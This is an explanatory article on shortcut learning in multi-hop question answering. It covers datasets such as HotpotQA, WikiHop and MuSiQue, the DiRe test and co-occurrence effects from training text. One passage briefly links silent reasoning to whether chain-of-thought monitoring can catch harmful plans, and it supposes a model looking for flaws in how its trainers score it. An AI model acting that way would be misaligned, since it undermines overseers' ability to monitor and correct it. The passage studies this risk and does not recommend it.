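# Shortcut learning in multi-hop question answering: when a model can skip the intermediate entity

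## What does it mean to skip the intermediate entity?

Multi-hop question answering is the task of answering questions whose answers follow from two or more separate facts. For example, "In which country were the Summer Olympics held in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" depends on two facts: Johansson was born in 1984, and the 1984 Games took place in Los Angeles, in the United States. The question doesn't mention 1984, so a person answering from general knowledge has to work out the year first. Researchers write such questions to learn whether a language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues) does the same.

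The trouble is that a model could also answer "the United States" without ever looking for the year.

Skipping the intermediate entity is an example of shortcut learning, a problem found in neural networks generally. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. One of its examples is an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses a cow on a beach, because grass predicted "cow" well enough in the training pictures. Another is a student who learns a chapter by rote and outscores a classmate who understood it on a multiple-choice exam. Neither test contained items on which the shortcut and the intended solution would give different results, so the scores could not show which had been used. In multi-hop question answering, the intended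 solution goes through the intermediate entity, and a shortcut is any route to the right answer that does not.

### Three routes to "the United States"

The usual notation writes a fact as a triplet: an entity, a relation and a second entity. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, write a two-hop question as two triplets, (e1, r1, e2) and (e2, r2, e3), which share an entity. For the Johansson question:

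- e1, the head entity, is Scarlett Johansson, whom the question names;
- r1 is the relation "year of birth";
- e2, the bridge entity, is 1984, which the question only describes;
- r2 is the relation "host country of that year's Summer Olympics";
- e3, the answer entity, is the United States.

Each triplet alone is a one-hop fact. Yang and colleagues use only relations with a single correct value, or one clearly best-known value, so that a relation behaves like a function: r1(e1) = e2 and r2(e2) = e3. The answer to the whole question is r2(r1(e1)). Composition means evaluating the inner function first, so r1(Johansson) = 1984 and then r2(1984) = United States.

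A head-answer shortcut goes straight from e1 to e3. Johansson is American, and her name often appears beside the country's name, so a model that has linked the two can produce the right answer without using birth years or the Olympics. A relation-answer shortcut starts from the wording of r2 instead. The United States has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other country, so it is a decent guess for any question about a host country, regardless of whom the question names.

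For Johansson, all of these routes give the same answer. If the same question is asked about the Brazilian footballer Neymar, born in 1992, the answers differ. Composition gives Spain, because Barcelona hosted the 1992 Games. The head-answer shortcut gives Brazil, and the relation-answer shortcut still gives the United States. So although a shortcut by definition produces a right answer, wrong answers to similar questions tend to reveal it.

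Sometimes a model can answer from part of the head entity's name alone. In the question "In which country is the home city of the University of Washington?", the bridge entity is Seattle, but the word "Washington" already suggests the United States, so a model could answer correctly while knowing nothing about the university. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, discuss a similar one-hop case, in which a model correctly guesses that Enrico Fermi was born in Rome because his name is Italian. They do not object to such a guess when the model never met the fact in training, since it can then do no better, but they do object when the model relies on the name even though its training text contained the fact.

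Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, points out that texts introduce Andrew Johnson as "the 17th US president" so often that the phrase works almost as his name. A question about the 17th president's birthday formally has two hops but is closer to one in practice. The model still uses the intermediate entity, Johnson, so this is not strictly a shortcut, but the question is a poor test of composition.

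### Memorised answers and loose associations

The direct link from e1 to e3 can be either of two rather different things, and it is easy to run them together.

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, describe a model that has stored a whole chain as if it were one relation. Their example asks which continent will host the next Olympic Games, with Japan as the host country. The training text may have stated the answer directly, as (the next Olympic Games, continent of the host country, Asia). The model would then have memorised the answer to this exact question as a single fact, whereas composition would require two.

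Ju and colleagues also ask for the country of citizenship of Twitter's CEO. They counted 35,435 co-occurrences of "Twitter" and "United States of America" in Wikipedia. A model can use that association to get the right country even if no training document stated the CEO's citizenship. But the association is unrelated to citizenship, so a model relying on it would be just as likely to answer "United States" when asked for the home country of one of Twitter's foreign investors.

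Elazar and colleagues drew much the same line for one-hop facts. They consider a model completing the sentence "Barack Obama was born in", and they test three hypotheses about where the completion comes from:

- exact match, where the model has memorised a sentence and repeats the place it contained;
- subject-object co-occurrence, where the model picks the place that appears most often with Obama (Chicago, in their illustration) and disregards "born";
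- pattern-object co-occurrence, where the model picks the place that appears most often with the words "was born in" and disregards Obama.

The co-occurrence hypotheses are earlier, one-hop versions of the head-answer and relation-answer shortcuts, which some papers still call subject-object and relation-object shortcuts. Elazar and colleagues estimated from training-data statistics, without retraining the models, that these heuristics influence the predictions of the 32 language models they examined.

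The distinction is useful in practice because the failures differ. A model that memorised one sentence will probably fail when someone rephrases it, as Elazar and colleagues note. A model that relies on a loose association can handle rephrasing but fails when the relation changes, because it keeps giving the same answer. Rephrasing won't always reveal memorisation, though, because a model trained on many different wordings of the combined fact may well have learned it in a form that no longer depends on any of them.

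A model may also use more than one route at once. Yang and colleagues expect a prediction to draw on several pathways, from matching words that often occur together to proper multi-hop reasoning. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) cites an example from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who traced the internal computation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two-hop circuits alongside shortcut circuits. For the Johansson question, both kinds of circuit could contribute to the answer "United States". It may therefore be more useful to ask how much the answer depended on a shortcut than whether the model took one.

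### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

In the examples so far, the model has to recall the facts from its weights, but an experimenter can also put them in the prompt. Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference with the singer of the song "Superstition". A prompt may state that the singer is Stevie Wonder and that Stevie Wonder's mother is Lula, and then ask for the mother of the singer of "Superstition". The model then only has to connect the two statements. Without them, it must also recall both facts.

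The added difficulty of recall has to do with how a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, is built. Its layers are stacked, and the computation runs through them once, from bottom to top, for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produces. To compose facts from its weights, the model has to retrieve "1984" at some layer and still have layers left above in which to look up the host country. If the weights that store the second fact are below those that store the first, the model retrieves the bridge entity too late to use it. Balesni and colleagues reason that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, the order would be right about half the time, so bad ordering alone should still leave accuracy near 50%. When the facts are in the prompt, the model doesn't have to retrieve them from its weights. They speculate that composition gets easier because attention,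 the mechanism by which a layer draws on other parts of the text, can reach both statements at once.

The easier task is still hard for some models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models trained from scratch and tested with a prompt of seven short sentences: three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question. Random guessing scores 33.3%. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did better, scoring about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that improvement. By contrast, Greenblatt gave Anthropic's much more capable Claude Opus 4.5 a lookup table for each hop, and the model followed two and three hops without error when the prompt repeated the problem and the tables. That test is lenient because it requires only exact word matching, but the gap between the two results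 is still very large.

The shortcuts also differ between the settings. A model learns a link between Johansson and the United States from training text, whereas the wording of a passage in the prompt can reveal the answer.

### Latent reasoning and chain of thought

A model can answer at once, or it can first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Latent reasoning happens inside the model before it writes anything. Balesni and colleagues give the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" With a chain of thought, the model writes that the performer is John Lennon and that his spouse is Yoko Ono. Without one, the first thing it writes has to be "Yoko Ono".

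Models often know both one-hop facts and still fail the latent version. Press and colleagues (2023) measured this failure with the compositionality gap, which is the fraction of two-hop questions for which a model can answer the one-hop questions separately but does not combine them. Writing out the bridge entity removes most of the difficulty. The simplest reason is that it turns one hard question into two easy ones. Once the model has written "1984", it only has to say which country hosted the 1984 Summer Olympics. The written year also re-enters the network at the bottom layer, so the order in which the layers store the facts no longer matters.

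Balesni and colleagues add the hypothesis that a model may hold the bridge entity in one form when producing its name and another when reading it. For example, a model might learn two invented facts, that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The first fact trains the model to produce "Hay" as an output, and the second trains it to start from "Hay" as an input. Nothing in this training makes the internal state that leads to the output "Hay" usable for looking up Hay's birthplace. If the model writes the name down, the output becomes an input, which avoids the mismatch.

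*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this in small transformers trained from scratch on made-up symbols. The models learned all the one-hop facts but practised two-hop questions on only some of them. They eventually answered new two-hop questions reliably if the second fact had appeared in the two-hop training questions, but accuracy stayed near chance if they had seen that fact only on its own. Even then, the lower layers formed the bridge entity correctly. The upper layers had learned from isolated facts to pass on an answer that was already present, and could not use the bridge entity to look up a new one. This supports the hypothesis but doesn't settle it for larger systems such as commercial models, since the networks had only eight layers and were trained on symbols.

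A model that writes out a chain of thought still has to know both facts. Even if it writes the correct bridge entity, its answer may not have depended on that entity. Balesni and colleagues note that written reasoning does not always reflect the process that led to the answer.

### Why the route matters when the answer is right

Whether a model skips the intermediate entity matters a good deal when a test score is read as a measure of reasoning, because the model gets credit on every question like the Johansson one for a composition it may not have performed. The SOCRATES test set filters out such questions to measure latent composition on real facts. The model's route hardly matters to someone who only wants to know where the 1984 Olympics took place.

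Whether a model composes facts or skips the intermediate entity also matters when someone edits a fact in its weights. A model that composes should use the edited one-hop fact in every answer that depends on it, but a model that links the question directly to the answer can still give the old answer. For example, it might still say the Olympics were held in Asia after an edit has moved them to France.

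The least settled issue is how much a model can work out without visible steps. This matters to Balesni and colleagues because people can monitor a written chain of thought. If models could not combine even two facts silently, they would probably have to write out the far longer reasoning behind a seriously harmful plan. Shortcuts make models look better at silent reasoning than they are, but artificial tests can make them look worse. The models Balesni and colleagues tested failed completely at combining two invented facts learned in separate documents, yet reached roughly 20% accuracy when one of the two was a real fact from pretraining, the initial training on general text. Newer models also do better. On a set of two-hop questions that Greenblatt designed to be hard to memorise or guess, GPT-4 answered 9.7% correctly without written steps and Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%.

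Balesni and colleagues are unsure how well trivia of this kind represents the reasoning that worries them. For example, a model looking for flaws in how its trainers score it might already have most of the relevant facts in its prompt.

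## What shortcuts appear when the facts are supplied in the text?

A reading-comprehension test gives a model a question and passages that contain the answer. In the multi-hop version, the two facts needed are in different passages, and the model should have to find the bridge entity in one and look it up in the other. But because the answer is in the text, a model may be able to pick it out without using the first fact.

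Much of the evidence comes from two datasets. In *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) released 113,000 questions based on Wikipedia. Crowd workers read two articles and wrote a question that required both. Yang, Qi and colleagues then added eight distractors, paragraphs that resemble the question in wording but aren't needed to answer it. The model has to find the answer among all ten paragraphs. Most of the questions are bridge questions, which link two paragraphs through a shared entity. About a fifth are comparison questions, such as which of two writers was born first. *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) points out that the workers never saw the distractors, so they could not tell whether a model given all ten paragraphs would need both of their articles.

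Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel built the other dataset, WikiHop, automatically (*Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, 2017). They took facts such as (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, India) from Wikidata, a public database, and kept those whose answer does not appear in the Wikipedia article about the subject. Starting from that article, they followed links to other articles until they reached the right answer, along with wrong answers of the same type. For example, the article on the Hanging Gardens mentions both Mumbai and the Arabian Sea. The Mumbai article leads to India, while the Arabian Sea article also leads to Pakistan, Iran and Somalia. The model gets the opening paragraphs of these articles and has to choose the answer from a list of candidates.

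Welbl and colleagues checked WikiHop for shortcuts before releasing it and found a large one. They had collected the documents for each question by following links, so certain documents tended to appear with certain answers. If the London article was present, for example, the answer was probably the United Kingdom, whatever the question. A rule based only on these pairings chose the right candidate 74.6% of the time. The researchers discarded every question that contained a strong pairing, which reduced the rule's accuracy to 36.7% but shrank the training set from about 528,000 questions to 44,000.

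Annotators also judged that, even after filtering, 44.1% of the questions whose answers followed from the documents needed only one document. One such question asks for the citizenship of Witold Cichy. The intended reasoning goes through his birthplace, a town in southern Poland, but the first document already contains the words "Polish footballer".

### Reading one paragraph at a time

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested HotpotQA with a model that could not combine paragraphs. They ran BERT, a language model from 2018, on each of the ten paragraphs separately. Each time, the model proposed an answer and scored how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. They took the final answer from the paragraph with the lowest "no answer" score.

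This model reached 67.1 F1, a score out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answer. The best published system in the comparison scored 69.8, although on a different part of the data. BERT and the other models in these studies are far weaker than current ones, so the scores are now useful mainly as evidence about the questions.

In one of their examples, the question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a certain Congolese reserve protects. The bridge entity is the bonobo. One paragraph links it to the reserve, and another gives its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". Only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a model can answer from that paragraph alone by looking for an animal with a former name and ignoring the reserve. This relation-answer shortcut works much better here than a blind guess because the passages leave so few possible answers.

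Min and colleagues also cut each question to five words, starting from the question word. The bonobo question would become "What is the former name", which mentions neither the animal nor the reserve. The one-paragraph model still scored 52.1.

People can use these shortcuts too. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions with one of the two necessary paragraphs removed, and the students scored 82.1 F1. Another group, who saw all ten paragraphs, scored 87.4. To find out why, Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

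- 27 needed both hops;
- 35 had weak distractors, as in the bonobo example, and might have needed both hops if the other paragraphs had been better chosen;
- 26 contained redundant information, such as a question that describes the founder of Kaiser Ventures at length although the company had only one founder;
- 8 were really one-hop questions, with everything needed in a single sentence.

They excluded the remaining 4 because the recorded answers were wrong or ambiguous. Better distractors could therefore fix about a third of the questions, but the questions with redundant information would still be solvable in one hop with any distractors.

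Comparison questions were harder to answer by shortcut. The one-paragraph model did little better than chance on those that needed facts about both entities. For example, it is hard to tell which of two writers was born first from a paragraph about only one of them.

In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) tested whether a model could find a sentence containing the answer by scoring each sentence against the question separately. It succeeded on 66.1% of WikiHop questions and 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, whereas a random choice would have succeeded on about 6%. Word matching explains some of this. One HotpotQA question asks where the hotel company that the Oberoi family is part of has its head office. The answer sentence describes the Oberoi Group as "a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", so it shares most of its words with the question.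 The results may overstate how many questions a one-hop model could solve, because finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, and Chen and Durrett note that some HotpotQA sentences contain several plausible answers.

### Answering from the options alone

Chen and Durrett then removed the passages and tested a "no context" model that was given only the question and the list of candidate answers. On WikiHop, it chose the correct answer 59.7% of the time. Three published systems that used the passages scored between 56.0% and 64.8%.

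They suggest that the model was ruling out candidates of the wrong type. If a question asks for someone's employer and only one candidate is an organisation, the model can choose it by type alone. WikiHop's creators had tried to prevent this by including wrong candidates of the same type. However, they counted an entity as the right type if it had ever answered that kind of question in the database, so a list could still contain a mix of types.

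HotpotQA normally has no candidate list, so Chen and Durrett made one for each question from the correct answer and nine entities picked at random from the paragraphs. The no-context model scored 68.0%, and a reading model trained on the same multiple-choice questions scored only 70.0%. Random candidates are easy to rule out, as Chen and Durrett acknowledge, and a careful test designer would choose better ones. But the same reading model scored 76.0% when they trained it to mark the answer in the text and used the list only at test time. When trained with the list, the model apparently learned to match questions to candidates and made less use of the passages.

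### Adding documents that punish word matching

These experiments show that a restricted model can get many questions right, but not that a model able to read everything relies on the same shortcuts. Jiang and Bansal tested whether it does by adding documents that would mislead a word-matching model without changing the correct answer.

One of Jiang and Bansal's questions goes from the singer Sachin Warrier to his former employer, Tata Consultancy Services, and then to the city of its headquarters, Mumbai. No distractor mentioned a headquarters, so a model could find the answer by looking for that word. Jiang and Bansal copied the paragraph about the company and replaced "Mumbai" with "Delhi". Changing only the city would have created a second correct answer, so they also replaced the company's name with a random title, "Valencia Street Circuit". The text now contained two companies with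 headquarters, and a model needed the bridge entity to pick the right one. A name that appeared nowhere else might have revealed which paragraph was fake, so they also added a genuine document with the same title.

Jiang and Bansal found that 26 of the 50 bridge questions they sampled allowed a model to skip the first hop. That is a smaller share than Min and colleagues found, but Jiang and Bansal counted only this one pattern, and both samples were small.

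They measured exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the correct one. A standard reading model's score fell from 42.3 to 26.7 when they added the fake documents. In 96.3% of cases where a previously correct answer became wrong, the new answer came at least partly from a fake document, which is good evidence that the model had been matching words. The score fell less, from 43.1 to 34.0, for a version they also trained to mark the sentences supporting its answer.

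Training on fake documents raised the standard model's score on the altered questions to 37.7, but a result from Min and colleagues makes it doubtful that the model had learned to compose. They chose new distractors specifically to fool their one-paragraph model, and its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8 F1. After retraining on distractors chosen in the same way, it recovered to 60.1. That model still could not combine paragraphs, so it must have found other one-hop clues. Jiang and Bansal built their distractors differently, and theirs were probably harder to dismiss from one paragraph alone. Even so, recovery after retraining isn't evidence of composition unless something else rules out a new shortcut.

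Jiang and Bansal did better with a model they trained to find the bridge entity before the answer. It scored 34.7 on the altered questions without training on fake documents, and 40.7 after training on them.

There is also some evidence that early models combined documents at least occasionally. Welbl and colleagues removed every WikiHop document that mentioned none of the candidate answers, which often removed the first hop. In a version of the task that replaced candidate names with placeholders, the accuracy of BiDAF, the stronger of their two reading models, fell from 54.5% to 44.6%. But it fell only from 59.8% to 57.7% on the questions that annotators had confirmed to need several documents, where the loss should have mattered most.

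### The DiRe condition

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) wanted to estimate how much of any model's score came from shortcuts, without building a special restricted model. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, they define disconnected reasoning (DiRe) as handling the supporting facts separately, never using one to select or interpret another.

Let C be all the passages that come with a question, F the supporting facts among them (at least two), and A the correct answer. The test for a given model then works as follows:

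1. Split F into two parts, F1 and F2. Neither part may be empty, they may not overlap, and together they must contain every supporting fact.
2. Give the model the question and all the passages except F2. Record its answer, a1, and its confidence in that answer, s(a1).
3. Give the model the question and all the passages except F1. Record a2 and s(a2).
4. Keep whichever answer has the higher confidence. If it equals A, the model meets the DiRe condition on this question.

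The distractors stay in the text both times. Two supporting facts can be split into two groups in only one way, but n facts can be split in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, and the model meets the condition if any of these splits produces the correct answer. For the related task of identifying the supporting facts, the model meets the condition if the two sets of facts it picks out combine to give exactly F.

Take the question about the Summer Olympics in the year of Scarlett Johansson's birth, with these passages:

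- Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984. (F1)
- The 1984 Summer Olympics took place in the United States. (F2)
- The 1984 Winter Olympics took place in Yugoslavia. (distractor)

Suppose that without F2, the model can identify the year but can find only the Winter Games, so it answers "Yugoslavia" with a confidence of 0.3. Without F1, it can't identify the year, but the passages mention only one Summer Olympics, so it answers "United States" with a confidence of 0.9. The second answer is chosen because its confidence is higher, and it is correct. The model has met the DiRe condition because it reached the correct answer without seeing both facts in a single run.

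Two more distractors could place the 1992 Summer Games in Spain and the 2000 Games in Australia. Without F1, the model then has three host countries and no way to choose between them. If its top answer is a guess of "Spain" with a confidence of 0.4, it is wrong and does not meet the condition. A lucky guess of "United States" would still meet it.

Trivedi and colleagues applied the test to XLNet, a 2019 language model they had trained on HotpotQA. They counted a question towards disconnected reasoning only to the extent that the model also answered it correctly when given all the passages. XLNet's answers scored 71.9 F1, but only 17.5 of those points remained after they subtracted what disconnected reasoning could explain. A much simpler, older model scored lower overall but had about the same remainder. When the models had to give both the answer and the supporting paragraphs, XLNet beat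 the older model by 14 points overall but by only 3 in the part of the score that required connecting facts, so most of the apparent progress in multi-hop reasoning was better use of shortcuts.

The DiRe test estimates what a model does with all the passages present, since the model might behave differently when one is missing. To check the estimate, Trivedi and colleagues trained the models a little on the altered inputs, and the results barely changed. They also tested a version of XLNet that read one paragraph at a time, and the DiRe test attributed nearly all of its score to disconnected reasoning, as it should.

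### Teaching a model to notice a missing fact

If a model never connects two facts, removing one of them should not change how it treats the other. Trivedi and colleagues used this idea to make HotpotQA harder to solve by shortcuts. They turned each question into a group of three examples. Two examples each lack one supporting paragraph, and the model should report that the passages are insufficient. The third contains both supporting paragraphs but lacks a random distractor, so all three have the same number of paragraphs. The model scores zero for the whole group if it misjudges whether the passages are sufficient in any of the three. Otherwise it gets the normal score for its answer to the complete example.

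In the Johansson example, a model that answers "United States" because the text mentions only one Summer Olympics would give the same answer if the birth year were removed, so it would fail the group.

Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on the disconnected inputs to see how well a strong model could do by exploiting them. It reached 59.8 F1 on the original HotpotQA and 40.7 on the transformed version. The new scoring rule is stricter, which could lower scores for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, but they argue from separate checks that strictness does not explain the drop. In one check, people examined 115 of the remaining paragraphs and found only two that could have replaced a missing fact. The transformation also reduced disconnected reasoning more than Jiang and Bansal's fake documents did, and using both reduced it further.

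These figures measure how easily a model can use shortcuts on the dataset, not whether a model trained on the transformed data composes facts elsewhere.

Guo, Gong and Lai (2022), in *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, changed the model's training instead of the questions. They treated each prediction as the sum of what the model could infer from one paragraph, from the others, and only from all of them together. To estimate each contribution, they replaced or scrambled some paragraphs during training. They applied the method to four HotpotQA models and reported that it reduced disconnected reasoning while preserving accuracy.

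The results for answers are more mixed. One model's disconnected score fell from 47.0 to 41.1 F1, but its ordinary score also fell, from 73.3 to 70.9. Another model's disconnected score rose from 44.5 to 48.3. The method worked more consistently for identifying the supporting sentences, where all four disconnected scores fell.

### Building questions from connected facts

For HotpotQA, people wrote complete two-hop questions that were meant to require both hops. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) started from one-hop questions and joined them only if a model could not answer the later one without the answer to the earlier one. The dataset has about 25,000 questions with two to four hops.

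Shortcuts matter more as questions get longer. Suppose a model performs each hop correctly with probability p, and can answer the last hop without the earlier ones with probability r. Working through all k hops succeeds with probability at most pᵏ, while skipping to the last hop succeeds with probability r for any k. If p is 0.9, a four-hop chain succeeds about 66% of the time, so a model that can guess the last hop 70% of the time does better by skipping the first three. A good dataset should therefore keep r below pᵏ.

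**Choosing one-hop questions.** Trivedi and colleagues collected one-hop questions, each with its paragraph and answer, from five existing datasets based on Wikipedia. They removed likely errors, including any question that five trained models all got completely wrong. They then looked for pairs in which the answer to the first question is a named entity that appears in the second. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, so that question can be paired with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" They checked automatically that the name referred to the same entity in both.

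Trivedi and colleagues then used two tests to filter out disconnected pairs. First, they had models answer the first question without any passage and dropped the pair if the models did well, since a model that already knows the answer doesn't need the passage. Second, they masked the bridge entity in the second question, leaving something like "Who succeeded ___?", and gave the models the correct paragraph with nine distractors. If the models could still usually find the answer, the first hop was unnecessary and the pair was dropped. Only 26.5% of the second questions survived. The researchers chained together pairs that had passed to build longer questions.

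**Limiting train-test leakage.** Leakage occurs when parts of the test appear in the training data, so a model can answer from memory. Trivedi and colleagues ensured that no multi-hop training question shared a one-hop question, an intermediate or final answer, or a supporting paragraph with a test question. A one-paragraph model scored 85.1 F1 on an ordinary random split, compared with 32.0 on their split. A model that saw the passages but no question scored 69.5 on the random split and 3.4 on theirs.

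Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, including distractors. Trivedi and colleagues found the distractors by searching for text similar to the one-hop questions with the bridge entities removed. They searched only paragraphs that supported other one-hop questions in their collection. When distractors came from all of Wikipedia, a model could identify many of the supporting paragraphs without seeing the question, presumably because those paragraphs looked different from ordinary ones.

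Crowd workers rewrote each chain as a question in natural English. For example, the Namibian pair became "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The workers also rejected chains in which the linking names referred to different things.

For a stricter edition, Trivedi and colleagues gave every question a second, unanswerable version by removing every paragraph that contained the answer to one of its hops. As in the transformed HotpotQA, a model earns credit only if it recognises which version is answerable. The one-paragraph model scored 35.7 F1 on the answerable test questions alone and 2.3 when it had to judge both versions.

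Trivedi and colleagues compared MuSiQue's answerable questions with HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, a 2020 dataset that its creators composed from a limited set of hand-written rules. They trained the models on 20,000 questions from each. All figures are F1 scores for the answer:

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
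| Model that sees only the question | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| DiRe score (disconnected reasoning) | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

The DiRe score for HotpotQA is higher than the 59.8 in the earlier study because a different model produced it. On MuSiQue, the best model scored 49.8, about 28 points below people. Trivedi and colleagues describe this gap as a threefold increase over existing datasets. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the best model was less than 4 points behind people, so the increase over that dataset was larger.

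The dataset's difficulty is not peculiar to transformers. Trivedi and colleagues tested an older kind of network that had played no part in the filtering, and it scored only 13.6. This matters because removing only what transformers of the time found easy would have made the dataset harder for them without making it a better test of composition. The filters still depend on the models that ran them, so a stronger model may use clues that those models did not. Even for models of the time, a DiRe score of 37.8 means that plenty of shortcuts remained.

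Current language models create a further difficulty because they have memorized many of the facts in Wikipedia. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that the DiRe test is unfair to a model that can supply a missing fact from memory. If an experimenter deletes the passage with Johansson's birth year, a model that has memorized the year can still combine the two facts correctly, but the test would record disconnected reasoning. The insufficient-context version reduces this problem by making the model judge what the passages contain. Other researchers avoid it by supplying the facts under invented names, so that the model has no memorized facts to use.

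## How does training text create a direct link from the first entity to the answer?

When a question comes without passages, any shortcut has to come from what the model learned in training. A model can learn a head-answer shortcut just because the first entity and the answer often appear together in its training text.

### What next-word prediction rewards

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next at each point in a text. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, −log p(w | c), where w is the token that came next and c is the text before it. The loss is 4.6 if the model gave that token a probability of 1%, and 0.7 if it gave it 50%.

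A link between Scarlett Johansson and the United States could form as follows:

1. A passage names Johansson and then, a sentence later, the United States. Her name is already in c when the model has to predict the country, so the adjustment makes "United States" more likely after a text that mentions her.
2. Other passages name both for different reasons. One is about her citizenship, another about a film's American box office.
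3. Part of each adjustment depends on the wording of the passage. But going from "Johansson" to "United States" helps in all of them, so that link keeps getting stronger.
4. Someone asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Johansson was born. The question contains her name and calls for a country, so "United States" gets a boost that has nothing to do with 1984.

The loss depends only on the probability the model gives the word, so a good guess reduces it whatever the reason for the guess. Learning the relation also reduces the loss, for example in passages where Johansson visits France. But Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, argue that neural networks learn simple word statistics faster. Once those statistics have brought the loss near its minimum, learning the relation can reduce it only slightly further.

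### One-hop answers that follow the counts

Elazar and colleagues looked for such links in one-hop facts. Their models fill in a missing word instead of predicting the next one, but training rewards the same kind of guess. For each subject, they found the two objects that most often shared a sentence with it in the training text. They then estimated how much more often the model's answer matched the most frequent object than the second most frequent, adjusting for the number of shared sentences.

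Their prompts included "anti-patterns", which call for the same type of answer but express a different relation. For a television series, an anti-pattern might concern the company that bought it instead of the network that first aired it. A model that ignores the relation will tend to give the same answer to both prompts.

For BERT-base, the estimated effect was 18.5 percentage points, which Elazar and colleagues interpret as the share of predictions that depend on the most frequent partner. A hypothetical model that always gave the correct answer would score only 0.2, so the effect isn't just a result of frequent partners often being correct. BERT-base's effect ranged from almost nothing for people's occupations to 57.7 points for the manufacturers of products. The estimates assume that no unmeasured factor influences both the counts and the answers, which Elazar and colleagues acknowledge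 they cannot test.

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, found a similar tendency in next-word models with up to 6 billion parameters. The largest, GPT-J, named Google as the owner of Bell Labs instead of Nokia. Google appears with Bell Labs in 5,167 training documents, and Nokia appears with it in 1,744. GPT-J did no better overall than a rule that always picks the object that appears most often with the subject, which got about 60% of the facts right when it could choose only from objects that fit the relation.

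In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer co-occurred with the subject more often than the right answer did. The figure reached 95% for the rarest subject-answer pairs, partly because when the right answer hardly ever appears with the subject, almost any wrong answer will appear with it more often.

Larger models recalled more facts but still did worse on rare pairs. Kang and Choi saw the same pattern in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also fine-tuned GPT-J (trained it further on a smaller set of text) after removing the pairs with the highest counts. This helped it memorise the rare facts left in the training set but did not help it recall other rare facts.

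### Why these links transfer poorly to reasoning

Co-occurrence can also weaken reasoning through the intermediate entity, because a one-hop fact learned as a word association may be hard to combine with other facts.

To test this, Zhang, Li and Wu invented 20 pairs of facts. In one pair, Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lions. They fine-tuned models on two kinds of text. The "narrative" text stated each fact in ten plain wordings, while the "referencing" text mentioned the answer only indirectly. For example, a passage might assign a colour to each of several cities and then say that the capital of Andoria is green. The colours applied only within that passage, and other cities appeared with the correct one, so counting names would not reveal the capital.

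They first checked what the models had learned with two ratios:

- comparison ratio = p(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p(another city | "The capital city of Andoria is")
- negation ratio = p(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

Both ratios should be well above 1 for a model that knows the fact. After training on the narrative text, the comparison ratio was high but the negation ratio was close to 1, meaning the models were about as likely to name Copperton after "is not" as after "is".

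LLaMA 3 8B, a model from Meta, then answered questions about the facts. The figures are percentages correct:

| | Narrative text | Referencing text |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Reversed question ("Which city is famous for its lion?") | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Two-hop question | 38.8 | 92.5 |

A model with 70 billion parameters did no better on two-hop questions after narrative training, scoring 35.0%.

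The researchers undid the fine-tuning in some layers and retested the models to find where the facts were stored. After narrative training, answers to direct questions depended mainly on the middle layers, while multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third. Resetting the upper two-thirds of the layers and retraining on the same narrative text raised two-hop accuracy from 38.8% to 51.2%. This supports their view that learned word associations had blocked the more useful form of the fact.

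The large gap between the two kinds of text may also be partly because referencing passages give a model two-hop practice. To predict the colour in one of these passages, the model has to identify the capital and then look up its colour. The gain was smaller with real facts recently added to Wikipedia, where referencing text raised multi-hop accuracy from 61.3% to 74.6%.

### Direct links across a whole chain

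Ju and colleagues looked for direct links between the first entity and the answer in 3,000 chains of two to four hops from MQuAKE-CF-3K, a dataset for testing models after a fact in them has been changed. In more than two-thirds of the chains, the two entities appeared together somewhere in Wikipedia. "Fanta" and "Atlanta", where Fanta's manufacturer has its headquarters, appeared together 25,834 times, while "Jerry Rivers" and "Donald Trump", the head of state of Rivers's country in the dataset, never did.

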